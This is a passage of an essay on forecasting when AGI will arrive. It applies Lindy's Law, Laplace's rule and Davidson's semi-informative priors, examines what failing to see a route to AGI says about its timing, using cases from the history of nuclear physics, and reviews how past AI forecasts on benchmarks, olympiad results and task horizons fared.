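Someone who thinks three separate ideas are missing can therefore reject Alexander's conclusion while accepting everything he assumes about the pace of research. But she has to defend both the number three and the claim that the ideas must come in order. If different teams can look for two ideas at once, the chance of finding both within five years is 0.43², or 18%. Uncertainty about the rate of breakthroughs also raises the chance slightly. Under Lindy's Law, the chance of finding two ideas one after the other within five years is (5/14)², or 13%, because a quick first breakthrough would suggest that the rate is high.

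### Laplace's rule and semi-informative priors

Alexander counts the years since the last big advance. One can instead count the years researchers have tried and failed to build AGI. The usual tool for this is Laplace's rule of succession, which Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will fail to rise tomorrow. He began by treating every probability of success between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updated on each observation. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success.

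Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied Laplace's rule to AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI research began in 1956, so by the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. The rule gave a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

Davidson thought this was much too high. With no failures yet, the rule gives the first attempt a 50% chance, so a forecaster using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The answer also depends on what counts as an attempt. If each attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%.

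Sevilla and Erdil solve the second problem by shrinking the length of each attempt toward zero, which makes time continuous. After T years of failure, the chance of success within the next t years is then t/(T + t). This is Lindy's Law, with T counted from the start of the field. In 2026, seventy years after the field began in 1956, the formula gives a 7% chance of AGI within five years. It gives a 36% chance of a transformer-sized advance in the same period, counting from 2017. Much of the dispute is about which start date to use. Using 2017 to forecast AGI means assuming that AI is one advance away from it, while using 1956 leaves out everything researchers have achieved since then.

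To solve the first problem, Davidson replaces the 50% with a lower first-trial probability, 1/N, which he bases on how long comparable projects took. After n failures, the next attempt has a 1/(N + n) chance, and

P(success within m more attempts) = m / (N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson's central value for N is 300, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or about 4%. In effect, he adds about 300 years of failure to the record. He calls the result a semi-informative prior because it uses general knowledge about research but not the details of AI.

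His evidence for N is thin, as he admits. He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved in a median of 75 years, but leaves out fields that failed. A set of notable mathematical conjectures gives a yearly chance of about 1 in 170, though proving a conjecture may have little in common with building AGI. He thinks any N from 100 to 1,000 is reasonable, which puts the chance by 2036 at 9% to 1.5%.

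A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual summary of the report, objected that AGI research has no clear "first trial" and that the framework is useless. Davidson defends the framework by arguing that the trials are a way to produce a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take, and that this distribution can be reasonable even if research does not consist of separate attempts.

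His method is easier to use on a single missing ability than on AGI as a whole. Take continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after deployment), which the researcher Steven Byrnes thinks present methods cannot provide. Suppose a forecaster thinks researchers have an even chance of solving a problem of this kind in about 20 years, and that they have already worked on it seriously for ten. With N = 20 and n = 10, the chance of a solution in the next five years is 5/34, or 15%. If she thinks the problem is harder and sets N at 50, the chance is 8%. Lindy's Law would give 33% for the same ten years of failure. She can defend her lower estimate by pointing to the similar problems she had in mind when she chose N.

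### Which advances to count

Alexander's list of landmarks looks tidy because he made it in hindsight. He included the advances that led to the approach that won and left out ideas that seemed as promising at the time but led nowhere. He also had to judge which advances were as big as the transformer.

Using more of the list changes the answer. If S advances have happened in the T years since the first of them, Sevilla and Erdil put the chance of another within t years at

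1 − (T / (T + t))^S

The table applies this to different choices from Alexander's list, with 2026 as the present.

| Advances that count | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer only | 25% | 36% |
| Deep learning and the transformer | 29% | 42% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, deep learning and the transformer | 14% | 22% |
| All four since 2010 | 50% | 66% |

The third row is low because of the 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron and deep learning. The last row is high because it counts chatbots and reasoning models as advances of the same rank. A sceptic may object that neither was a new paradigm, but Chollet considered reasoning to be what earlier language models had lacked. If he is right, the most recent breakthrough of the kind sceptics wanted came in 2024.

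The next advance as big as the transformer might also not be the one AGI needs. It might make models cheaper, or better at video, without removing the obstacle. If only half of such advances would remove it, the rate halves, which has the same effect as doubling a. The five-year chance under Lindy's Law then drops from 36% to 5/(18 + 5), or 22%. If only one in five would, the chance drops to 10%. This adjustment changes the estimate more than any of the choices about dates, but Alexander doesn't make it when moving from the arrival of a new paradigm to the arrival of AGI.

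### Harder discoveries, more researchers

Researchers may have made the easy discoveries first, in which case the next one will take more work. Alexander replies that fields usually attract more researchers as they grow, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems are starting to help. He therefore thinks Lindy's Law overestimates the wait.

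Davidson's report offers a way to include both effects. He counts each 1% increase in the total amount of research ever done as one attempt, instead of counting each year as one. A field that has done 100 years of work makes its next attempt after one more year of work, while a field that has done 10,000 needs another 100, so the method assumes that discoveries get harder. If total research doubles every seven years, the field still makes about ten attempts a year. If the amount of research done each year stops growing, attempts become rarer. This method raises his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting growth in computing power instead raises it to 15%. His overall figure, which mixes the methods and allows a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, is 8%.

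Lindy's Law can also allow for a rate that rises over time. If the yearly chance of a breakthrough has grown in proportion to the time since 2017, but nobody knows how large it is, Ord's result for rising rates gives a five-year chance of 1 − (9/14)², or 59%. Faster research could therefore offset much of the doubt about whether the next advance will be the right one.

After a breakthrough, developers still have to turn it into a powerful system. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander says developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres now exist. A company that believed in a new paradigm in 2030 could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. This is plausible for a method that runs well on today's chips and learns from data that companies already have. It is less plausible for a method that needs,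 for example, years of experience in the physical world. With even a two-year delay, AGI within five years would require the discovery within three, which lowers the chance under Lindy's Law from 36% to 25%.

Alexander also thinks the leading companies will risk little on alternatives to language models while scaling keeps improving them, but will look harder for a new paradigm once they need one. If scaling stops working, he predicts a few months of confusion while they try proposals they already have, after which progress will resume at the old rate. He gives no evidence for "a few months", and his companion post describes a case in which progress stalled. The airspeed record rose as new types of engine replaced those that had reached their limits, until ramjets topped out at about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor, so the record still stands. AI companies have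 far more to gain from a successor to language models, but money can only speed up the search if somebody has an idea worth testing.

### Why the forecast should be wide

Lindy's Law with a = 9 gives a 10% chance that the next transformer-sized advance comes within a year and a 10% chance that it takes more than 81 years. A constant rate of one in nine per year gives about the same chance for the first year, but a 10% chance of waiting more than 21 years. Uncertainty about the rate makes waits of many decades more likely but hardly changes the chance of an advance in the first year.

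In 2026 Ord gave a median forecast of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. By transformative AI he roughly means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. He argued that almost everyone's forecast should be about as wide as his, because informed people from many fields disagree and no one is in a good position to dismiss all the others.

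Ord adds that forecasters known for early dates also give wide ranges. Kokotajlo's single most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he left more than a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050. Ord thinks many arguments about timelines come from people describing different parts of similar probability distributions. His forecast supports both the claim that AI could transform the world in a few years and the claim that 10 to 20 years is more likely.

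He warns against using a wide range of possible dates as a reason to pick the one you prefer. If experts give a volcano a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor of the town below cannot plan as if it won't erupt just because that is also credible. A government that hears "AI needs a breakthrough" is in the same position, since even the less generous estimates above give a several per cent chance that the breakthrough comes within five years.

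The range should also change over time. Ord thinks that if scaling has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, this may be a sign that a new idea is needed. Lindy's Law would then lengthen the expected wait for one. If there has not been another advance the size of the transformer by 2035, the chance of one in the next five years will be 5/23, or 22%, instead of today's 36%.

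## What "I cannot see how" is worth as evidence

Few people forecast AGI from the dates of past breakthroughs. Most consult their own understanding of the field, and often what they report is a gap in it:

- "I can't see how anyone would build AGI, so it is far off."
- "I can't see anything that would stop it, so it is near."
- "I can't explain how this system does what it does, so I can't put a limit on what the next one will do."

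Not knowing something can be evidence about the world, but only if the person would probably have known it had the world been different.

### When nobody can see a route

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that failing to see a route to AGI is almost no evidence about how far away it is. A researcher who doesn't see how to do something feels the same whether the solution is two years away or fifty. The timing of a technology depends on what the best-informed people know, and most of the field doesn't know what they know. Researchers also judge a problem's difficulty by their present tools, which soon improve. When Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how old a neural network result has to be before one graduate student can reproduce it in a week, the most common answer was five years.

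He argued that people called powered flight decades away when it really was, and went on saying so, in the same state of mind, until it was almost there. He wasn't claiming that AGI was close. He supported his argument with stories about Wilbur Wright, Ernest Rutherford and Enrico Fermi, some of which hold up better than others.

### Wright, Rutherford and Fermi

In a 1908 speech, Wilbur Wright admitted telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. Wilbur had made the remark after a summer of disappointing glider tests, in which the wings produced much less lift than the published tables predicted. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel and measured lift themselves. So they lacked good data in 1901, and it took them months to get it.

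Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011) defends him. He was discussing a new accelerator that fired protons at atoms, and he was right that it would use more energy than it released. According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, he also limited his claim to "the means at present at our disposal". But a footnote in Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) quotes him as believing that we are "not likely ever" to control atomic energy on a commercially useful scale.

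Rutherford may not have been sincere either. The blog post cites the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy and played the idea down because he feared a terrible weapon. If Jenkin is right, the speech isn't evidence of what Rutherford could see.

The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and was still thinking about it when he stopped at a red light in London. As he crossed the road, it occurred to him that some element might release two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. Each of those could split another atom, and in a large enough mass the reaction would sustain itself. He told other physicists about this chain reaction, but none of them was enthusiastic.

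Fermi's case dates from early 1939, just after the discovery that uranium atoms can split. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, describes how the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about chain reactions. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi pressed him, he said he meant a remote possibility, which he then put at 10%. He doubted that a splitting uranium atom would release enough neutrons. In December 1942 he ran the first chain reaction.

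Yudkowsky reports this as 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible, which is fair. But events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single case can't show that Fermi's estimate was bad. Yudkowsky also recalled, without citing a source, that a year later Fermi thought net power from fission was fifty years away, if it was possible at all. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *The "Last Universal Scientist" Takes Charge*, by 1940 Fermi's team had confirmed that fission releases several neutrons, and a chain reaction had become "a strong possibility". Fermi could still have thought useful power was far away, but Yudkowsky's recollection needs a source.

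### When the wait was long

Nuclear energy also provides a case where this kind of doubt was correct. *The Central Role of Energy*, an article about the chemist Frederick Soddy, describes how he and Rutherford had established by 1903 that atoms store more than a million times as much energy as any previously known source. Nobody knew how to control the release of that energy. A physicist who concluded in 1903 that atomic power was decades away would have been right.

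| Year | What physicists could not see | Wait for the first chain reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Any way to control the release of atomic energy | 39 years |
| 1933 | Any way to get more energy out than they put in | 9 years |
| 1939 | Whether uranium releases enough neutrons | under 4 years |

Waits can be much longer. In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed to know the densest way to stack spheres. Nobody saw a way to prove it until the 1950s, and the proof came in 1998.

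Physicists could have said "I can't see how" at all three dates in the table, which fits Yudkowsky's argument, but what they couldn't see had changed. In 1903 they had no mechanism. By 1934 Szilard had a mechanism but no element that would work. In 1939 Fermi had the element and doubted one number, which his team could measure. Failing to see a route is poor evidence on its own, but an exact account of what is missing is much better. If a sceptic can name one missing measurement and an experiment that would supply it, the wait may be short.

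Few people had that account at the time. Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. It wasn't published until 1949, so a physicist who had read everything in print in 1938 would not have found it. Outsiders are in a similar position when an AI company redacts evidence about its research, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment.

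### Wykstra's condition

Philosophers of religion have a test for when "I see none" supports "there is none". William Rowe described a fawn that is burned in a forest fire and suffers for days before it dies. He argued that because nobody can see any good that would justify God in allowing this, there probably isn't one. Stephen Wykstra replied in 1984 that not seeing such a good supports Rowe's conclusion only if we would probably see it if it existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* explains that philosophers call Rowe's step a "noseeum inference", after Midwestern bugs too small for campers to find even when they know the bugs are in the tent.

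*Foundations of Skeptical Theism* (Wykstra and Perrine, 2012) gives the example of a doctor who drops a needle on the floor, looks at it carefully, sees no viruses and wants to use it. His inspection is worthless as evidence that the needle is clean, because he would see no viruses even if they were there. If he had been checking for a bent tip, it would have been good evidence.

They put the condition in terms of probability. Evidence E can strongly support a claim H only if

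P(E | not-H) < 0.5

This is necessary but far from sufficient. They use "strong evidence" to mean roughly the kind that moves someone from 50% to 99%. That requires a likelihood ratio of 99, so P(E | not-H) can be at most about 1%.

Justin McBrayer objected that the condition rejects good evidence. Someone holds a lottery ticket and doesn't know whether it is the only one or one of a million. He learns that there are a million and concludes that he will lose. But McBrayer says everything would look the same to him now if he were going to win. Wykstra and Perrine answer that the condition is about conditional probabilities. If the man began by thinking the two sizes equally likely, then given that he wins, his ticket was almost certainly the only one. The chance that he would have learned of a million tickets is then about one in a million, so the evidence easily meets the condition.

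### Outsiders and insiders

For AGI, let H be the claim that it is far off and E the fact that someone sees no route to it. Say that "near" means within two years, and that two people start with even odds between near and far. One is an outsider who follows the field through published work. She would almost certainly see no route if AGI were far off (98%), but she probably wouldn't see one if it were near either (90%). After looking for a route and finding none, her probability for "far" should be

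0.98 / (0.98 + 0.90) = 0.52

The other is an insider at a leading company, who would see no route 95% of the time if AGI were far off but only 30% of the time if it were near. Her probability that AGI is far off rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30), or 76%.

| | No route seen, if AGI is far | No route seen, if AGI is near | Probability of "far" after seeing no route | Probability of "far" after seeing one |
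|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 98% | 90% | 52% | 17% |
| Insider | 95% | 30% | 76% | 7% |

The outsider is in the same position as the doctor. A reader who thought AI was further away than Yudkowsky did objected that absence of evidence is still weak evidence. That is correct, and in this example it changes the probability by two percentage points.

The insider's 76% applies only to the next two years. Her failure to see a route is fair evidence about the next year, but poor evidence over a decade. According to Yudkowsky, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10% nearly four years before he finished a reactor, and knew how to build one three months before he finished it. If "near" means within ten years, an insider might see no route 80% of the time even when AGI is near. Seeing no route would then raise her probability of "far" only to 54%.

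Seeing a route changes both people's estimates more than not seeing one, but only because of the table's assumption that they rarely imagine routes that don't work. Suppose an enthusiastic outsider thinks she sees a route 8% of the time when AGI is far off, instead of 2%. Then seeing one lowers her probability that AGI is far off to 44%, instead of 17%.

### "No blockers left"

In early 2023, employees of Conjecture, an AI safety company, wrote that they could think of no obstacle to AGI that would last more than six months once people put effort into removing it. Five years earlier, they had seen many such obstacles. Since then, developers had built capable agents, good image and speech models, and better robots. The Conjecture employees gave AGI a significant chance of arriving within five years.

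Likewise, seeing no obstacle is good evidence only if an obstacle would probably be visible, and many are not. Szilard's first candidate for a chain reaction was beryllium. According to the published masses, a beryllium atom had enough mass to fall apart and release a neutron, and he couldn't see why it didn't. He told a colleague that they should get hold of a large amount and try it. It would never have worked, because beryllium is stable. Szilard missed this because the published mass of helium, which everyone was using, was wrong.

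Suppose a researcher gives even odds that an obstacle remains. She thinks she would see no obstacle 80% of the time if there were none, and 50% of the time if there were one. When she looks and sees none, her probability that one remains should fall from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.8), or 38%. This is some evidence against an obstacle, but not enough to justify saying that none remains.

The Conjecture staff also weakened their own evidence. They invited readers who believed an obstacle remained to say so, but asked them not to name it, presumably to avoid helping anyone remove it. If critics don't name obstacles, the list of obstacles stays empty whether or not any exist. One reader bet that ten authors from the main machine-learning conferences could together name more than ten obstacles.

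Another reader, who had worked in AI on and off since 1979, thought at least one obstacle remained and could see no way past it in the short term. The reader considered their own failure to see a way weak evidence, since plenty of smarter, younger and more creative people were working on AI. The obstacle was that language models were much worse at acting as agents than at answering questions. METR's time horizons have since grown from a few minutes to at least 16 hours, so the reader was right not to give that failure much weight.

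In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, TsviBT grants that "no blockers" is a sensible assumption for familiar work. An engineer who has designed several similar parts can expect the next design to succeed unless she notices a problem, because she can fill in the details from experience. By the same reasoning, a company that has trained ten language models can reasonably expect the eleventh to work, but nobody has that kind of experience with AGI.

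He also considers the argument that, with so many people trying to build AGI, one of them will succeed unless something stops them all. He thinks this is roughly true but that people misuse it when they argue that we already know enough because, if we didn't, somebody would find out the rest. That argument treats a discovery nobody has made yet as something we already know.

This is a good criticism of the claim that no obstacle exists, but it matters less for the date of AGI if researchers soon find the missing idea. TsviBT expected a longer wait. He gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving in the following 10 to 15 years, with a median around 2075, and stressed that these were rough guesses. He thinks progress is limited by the number of original thinkers working on the nature of intelligence. That number has grown far more slowly than computing power, and many of their ideas have to come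 one after another. If AI systems start to supply such ideas, his argument for a long wait becomes much weaker. He admits that he has almost no idea how much more understanding AGI requires, so his forecast also rests partly on what he can't see.

### Systems that nobody can explain

Developers choose how to train a language model, but they don't design the methods it ends up using. The Conjecture staff noted that people discovered many of GPT-3's abilities only by playing with the finished model. In 2023 Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, said that researchers in his field do not know what these networks do.

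People can predict a system without understanding it, so it goes too far to conclude that anything might come next. METR's trend forecasts, for example, don't depend on knowing how a model solves a task. But without an explanation, a forecaster can't tell when the trend will break. The next model might gain an unexpected ability or stop improving at an unexpected limit.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford explains this mistake more precisely. Scientists often argue by elimination, listing the possible explanations, ruling out all but one, and accepting the one that remains. This works only if the right explanation is on the list. In a 2006 book, Stanford argued that it often wasn't, and that scientists repeatedly failed to think of an alternative that fitted their evidence just as well and that later scientists accepted.

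One of Stanford's examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin proposed that cells all over the body shed tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. It didn't occur to him that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material, so that the parent's body need not pass anything on. Critics reply that far more scientists are looking for alternatives today. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants also make scientists more cautious about unusual ideas.

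People on both sides of the AI debate have made mistakes because of possibilities they hadn't thought of. Hofstadter could think of no way to win at chess without general intelligence, and LeCun could think of no way to learn about objects on tables from text, but both turned out to be possible. Someone who can't imagine how a system did something impressive without understanding should therefore be as careful as someone who can't imagine how it could understand.

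One remedy is to keep some probability for explanations nobody has thought of. Suppose a model passes a hard test and an observer can think of two explanations. She gives 40% to memorised answers and 60% to general reasoning. If she then rules out memorisation, she will be certain that the model reasons. If she had instead given 30% to memorisation, 40% to reasoning and 30% to something she hadn't thought of, ruling out memorisation would leave her 0.40 / 0.70, or 57%, confident that the model reasons. The 30% for unknown explanations is a judgement, but she can base it on how often earlier surprises turned out to have a cause nobody had considered.

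### Uncertainty is not safety

Even if all these gaps in knowledge leave the future of AI very uncertain, that uncertainty is no reason to feel reassured. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander uses the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the argument that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He says people made this mistake for years about the date of AGI, arguing that nobody could know when it would come and then behaving as if it would not come soon.

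Alexander was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and that a catastrophe from AI is a "distant possibility" like every other future we might imagine. Alexander asks what we should think if astronomers spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody would find it comforting that we had no idea what it would do.

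Alexander looks for a better version of Cowen's argument. Cowen might mean that inventions have hardly ever threatened humanity, so this one probably won't. But Alexander could answer that whenever a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier human ancestor, it has wiped out its predecessor. The first comparison puts the risk near 0% and the second near 100%, and uncertainty gives us no basis for choosing between them. Or Cowen might mean that catastrophe is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance, but that figure depends entirely on how finely one divides the other outcomes.

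The same problem affects Alexander's own rule, which is to give a statement 50% when you know nothing about it. The rule is harmless for his example, "Are bloxors greeblic?", but it fails for dates. Someone who knows nothing can't give 50% to AGI within five years and also 50% to AGI within ten, unless she is sure it won't arrive in the second five years. And if she gives 50% to each of three ways the starship's visit might end, the total is already 150%.

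So ignorance isn't a reason for alarm either. One commenter on the exchange with Cowen noted that radical uncertainty should move both optimists and pessimists toward the middle. Someone who gives AGI within five years a 1% chance because she can't see how to build it should raise that number, and someone who gives it 95% because he can't see what would stop it should lower his.

How much to prepare is a separate question, because it also depends on what is at stake. When Fermi told Rabi that by a remote possibility he meant 10%, Rabi didn't dispute the number, but replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative about the chain reaction, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that it would happen and taking precautions.

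## The record of forecasts that were too slow and too fast

Researchers have been collecting dated forecasts about AI for years, and enough of the dates have passed to show how forecasters tend to go wrong. They have usually underestimated benchmark scores. Their forecasts about money, jobs and products have been too fast in some cases and too slow in others. The AGI forecasts that have failed so far all predicted it too early, but no forecast can be shown to be too late until AGI exists.

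### The MATH and MMLU contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters gave probability distributions for the best AI scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, became well known. MATH consists of problems from contests for strong high-school students, and computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on it. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects.

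| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasts. According to Planned Obsolescence, the blog of METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, the forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress.

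The 2021 paper that introduced MATH also made a modest claim about an obstacle, that if trends continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms and not just scale. About eighteen months later, Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, reached the 50% mark by picking the most common answer from many attempts. It is debatable whether that was a new algorithm, but if it was, it arrived soon after the paper said one would be needed.

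Luck made the MATH forecast look worse than it was. Google published Minerva's score on the day the question closed, so a day's delay would have changed the result. But forecasters with a strong record, whom Steinhardt paid separately, had given only about a 25% chance of a score above 50% even by 2026. On a benchmark of images altered to fool the system, however, progress was slower than the Hypermind forecast.

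In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both fairly close to the median. The Hypermind forecasters again put far too little probability on the MMLU result, GPT-4's 86.4%. Two questions are too few to show much about Steinhardt's skill, but the results suggest that a forecaster who studies last year's errors can avoid repeating them.

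### Olympiad gold

A larger test began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on the risks in question, and others were superforecasters, people with proven records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved by mid-2025. The table, taken from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, shows the probabilities participants gave to results that AI later achieved.

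| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The olympiad is a yearly contest in which the world's best high-school mathematicians write proofs for six new problems. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, although none solved the hardest problem. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that a year later several systems scored the full 42 points.

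Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, had already disagreed about how likely this result was. Manifold's prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes a summary that puts Christiano below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16% for a gold by 2025. After the result, someone who had found their general outlooks equally credible should have favoured Yudkowsky's by at least 2 to 1. That is a modest change for such a famous result, because neither man had expected it. The market itself stood at 45% on 12 July 2025, days before the news.

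Some of the tournament's forecasts were too low because forecasters had missed recent results. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva had just reached 50%. They later raised their forecasts. Both groups also expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost $100 million to $180 million. In 2023, Planned Obsolescence called that far too low.

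The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that simple formulas did well because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

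### Underestimates in 2025 and 2026

The institute now runs a three-year panel that surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies say is imminent.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing. A reader pointed out, though, that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while the best earlier models had each solved one and had together solved three different problems.

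Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest task, on METR's scale, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR listed Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

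The experts also gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the superforecasters gave even odds of one by 2028. At METR's slower long-run rate for its 50% horizon, a doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow from three hours to eight in about ten months. So the experts must have either expected progress to slow sharply or not worked out what the trend implied.

Cotra's own forecasts for 2026 were too slow as well, although she had come third out of 421 people in a similar survey for 2025. In January she chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year, and a 20% chance of doing each harder one. By mid-August, Planned Obsolescence judged that AI was passing these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of her forecast. Video and organising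 events were roughly on schedule, and there was no sign that an AI could plan a wedding for 100 guests.

### The Brier score and a survey from 2016

In 2016 the AI Impacts project asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a top-forty song. For each one, they gave the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, scored the median answers with the Brier score:

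Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability given to an event, and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Taken together, the researchers' forecasts were neither too slow nor too fast. They had expected about nine milestones to be met by February 2023, and Rethink Priorities counted ten. Their forecasts scored 0.21, where lower is better. They would have scored 0.26 if every predicted wait had been 1.5 times longer, and 0.29 if every wait had been 1.5 times shorter.

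The researchers scored about 0.21, but anyone who knew only that AI would master ten of the 32 tasks, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored about the same. So the researchers were right about the overall pace but showed little skill at predicting which tasks AI would master first. Progress was faster than they expected in language and programming, and slower in games and robotics.

With so few tasks, single judgements also matter a lot. Rethink Priorities decided that AI couldn't yet write a high-school essay that would earn high marks. Counting that task as achieved would have raised the score to 0.24, barely better than answering 50% every time. The researchers had also been 90% sure that AI would soon beat people at Angry Birds. It hadn't, probably because no leading laboratory had seriously tried.

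AI Impacts repeated the survey in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. The experts said several milestones were years away, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached them within months. Accurate forecasts in one period did not guarantee accurate forecasts in the next, even when similar experts answered similar questions.

### What Metaculus got wrong

Open Philanthropy (2023) looked for bias in a contest on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. By June 2023, 69 of the contest's 111 questions about AI had clear answers. For each of these, Open Philanthropy calculated the percentile of the forecast distribution at which the true value fell. These percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100 if forecasters have no bias, but bunch at the high end if they expect too little progress.

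The percentiles showed no bias on average because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and the number of research papers. They were also slightly too optimistic about economic measures such as the share prices of technology companies, though that could have been chance.

The study's author doubted that all of these questions measured AI progress. Some computing questions were about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Other questions were about the number of papers posted in six months, which depends partly on conference deadlines. Most questions resolved before GPT-4 came out or shortly after. Overall, the forecasts were only a little better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers.

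### The survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to make forecasts for 2025. Most of the 421 respondents had worked on AI or studied it, usually for no more than five years. Half the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts for 2025 with what happened.

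| Measure | Before | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
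| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasts of benchmark scores had improved a lot since 2021. Some respondents had called Cybench hard without checking the trend in its scores, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous.

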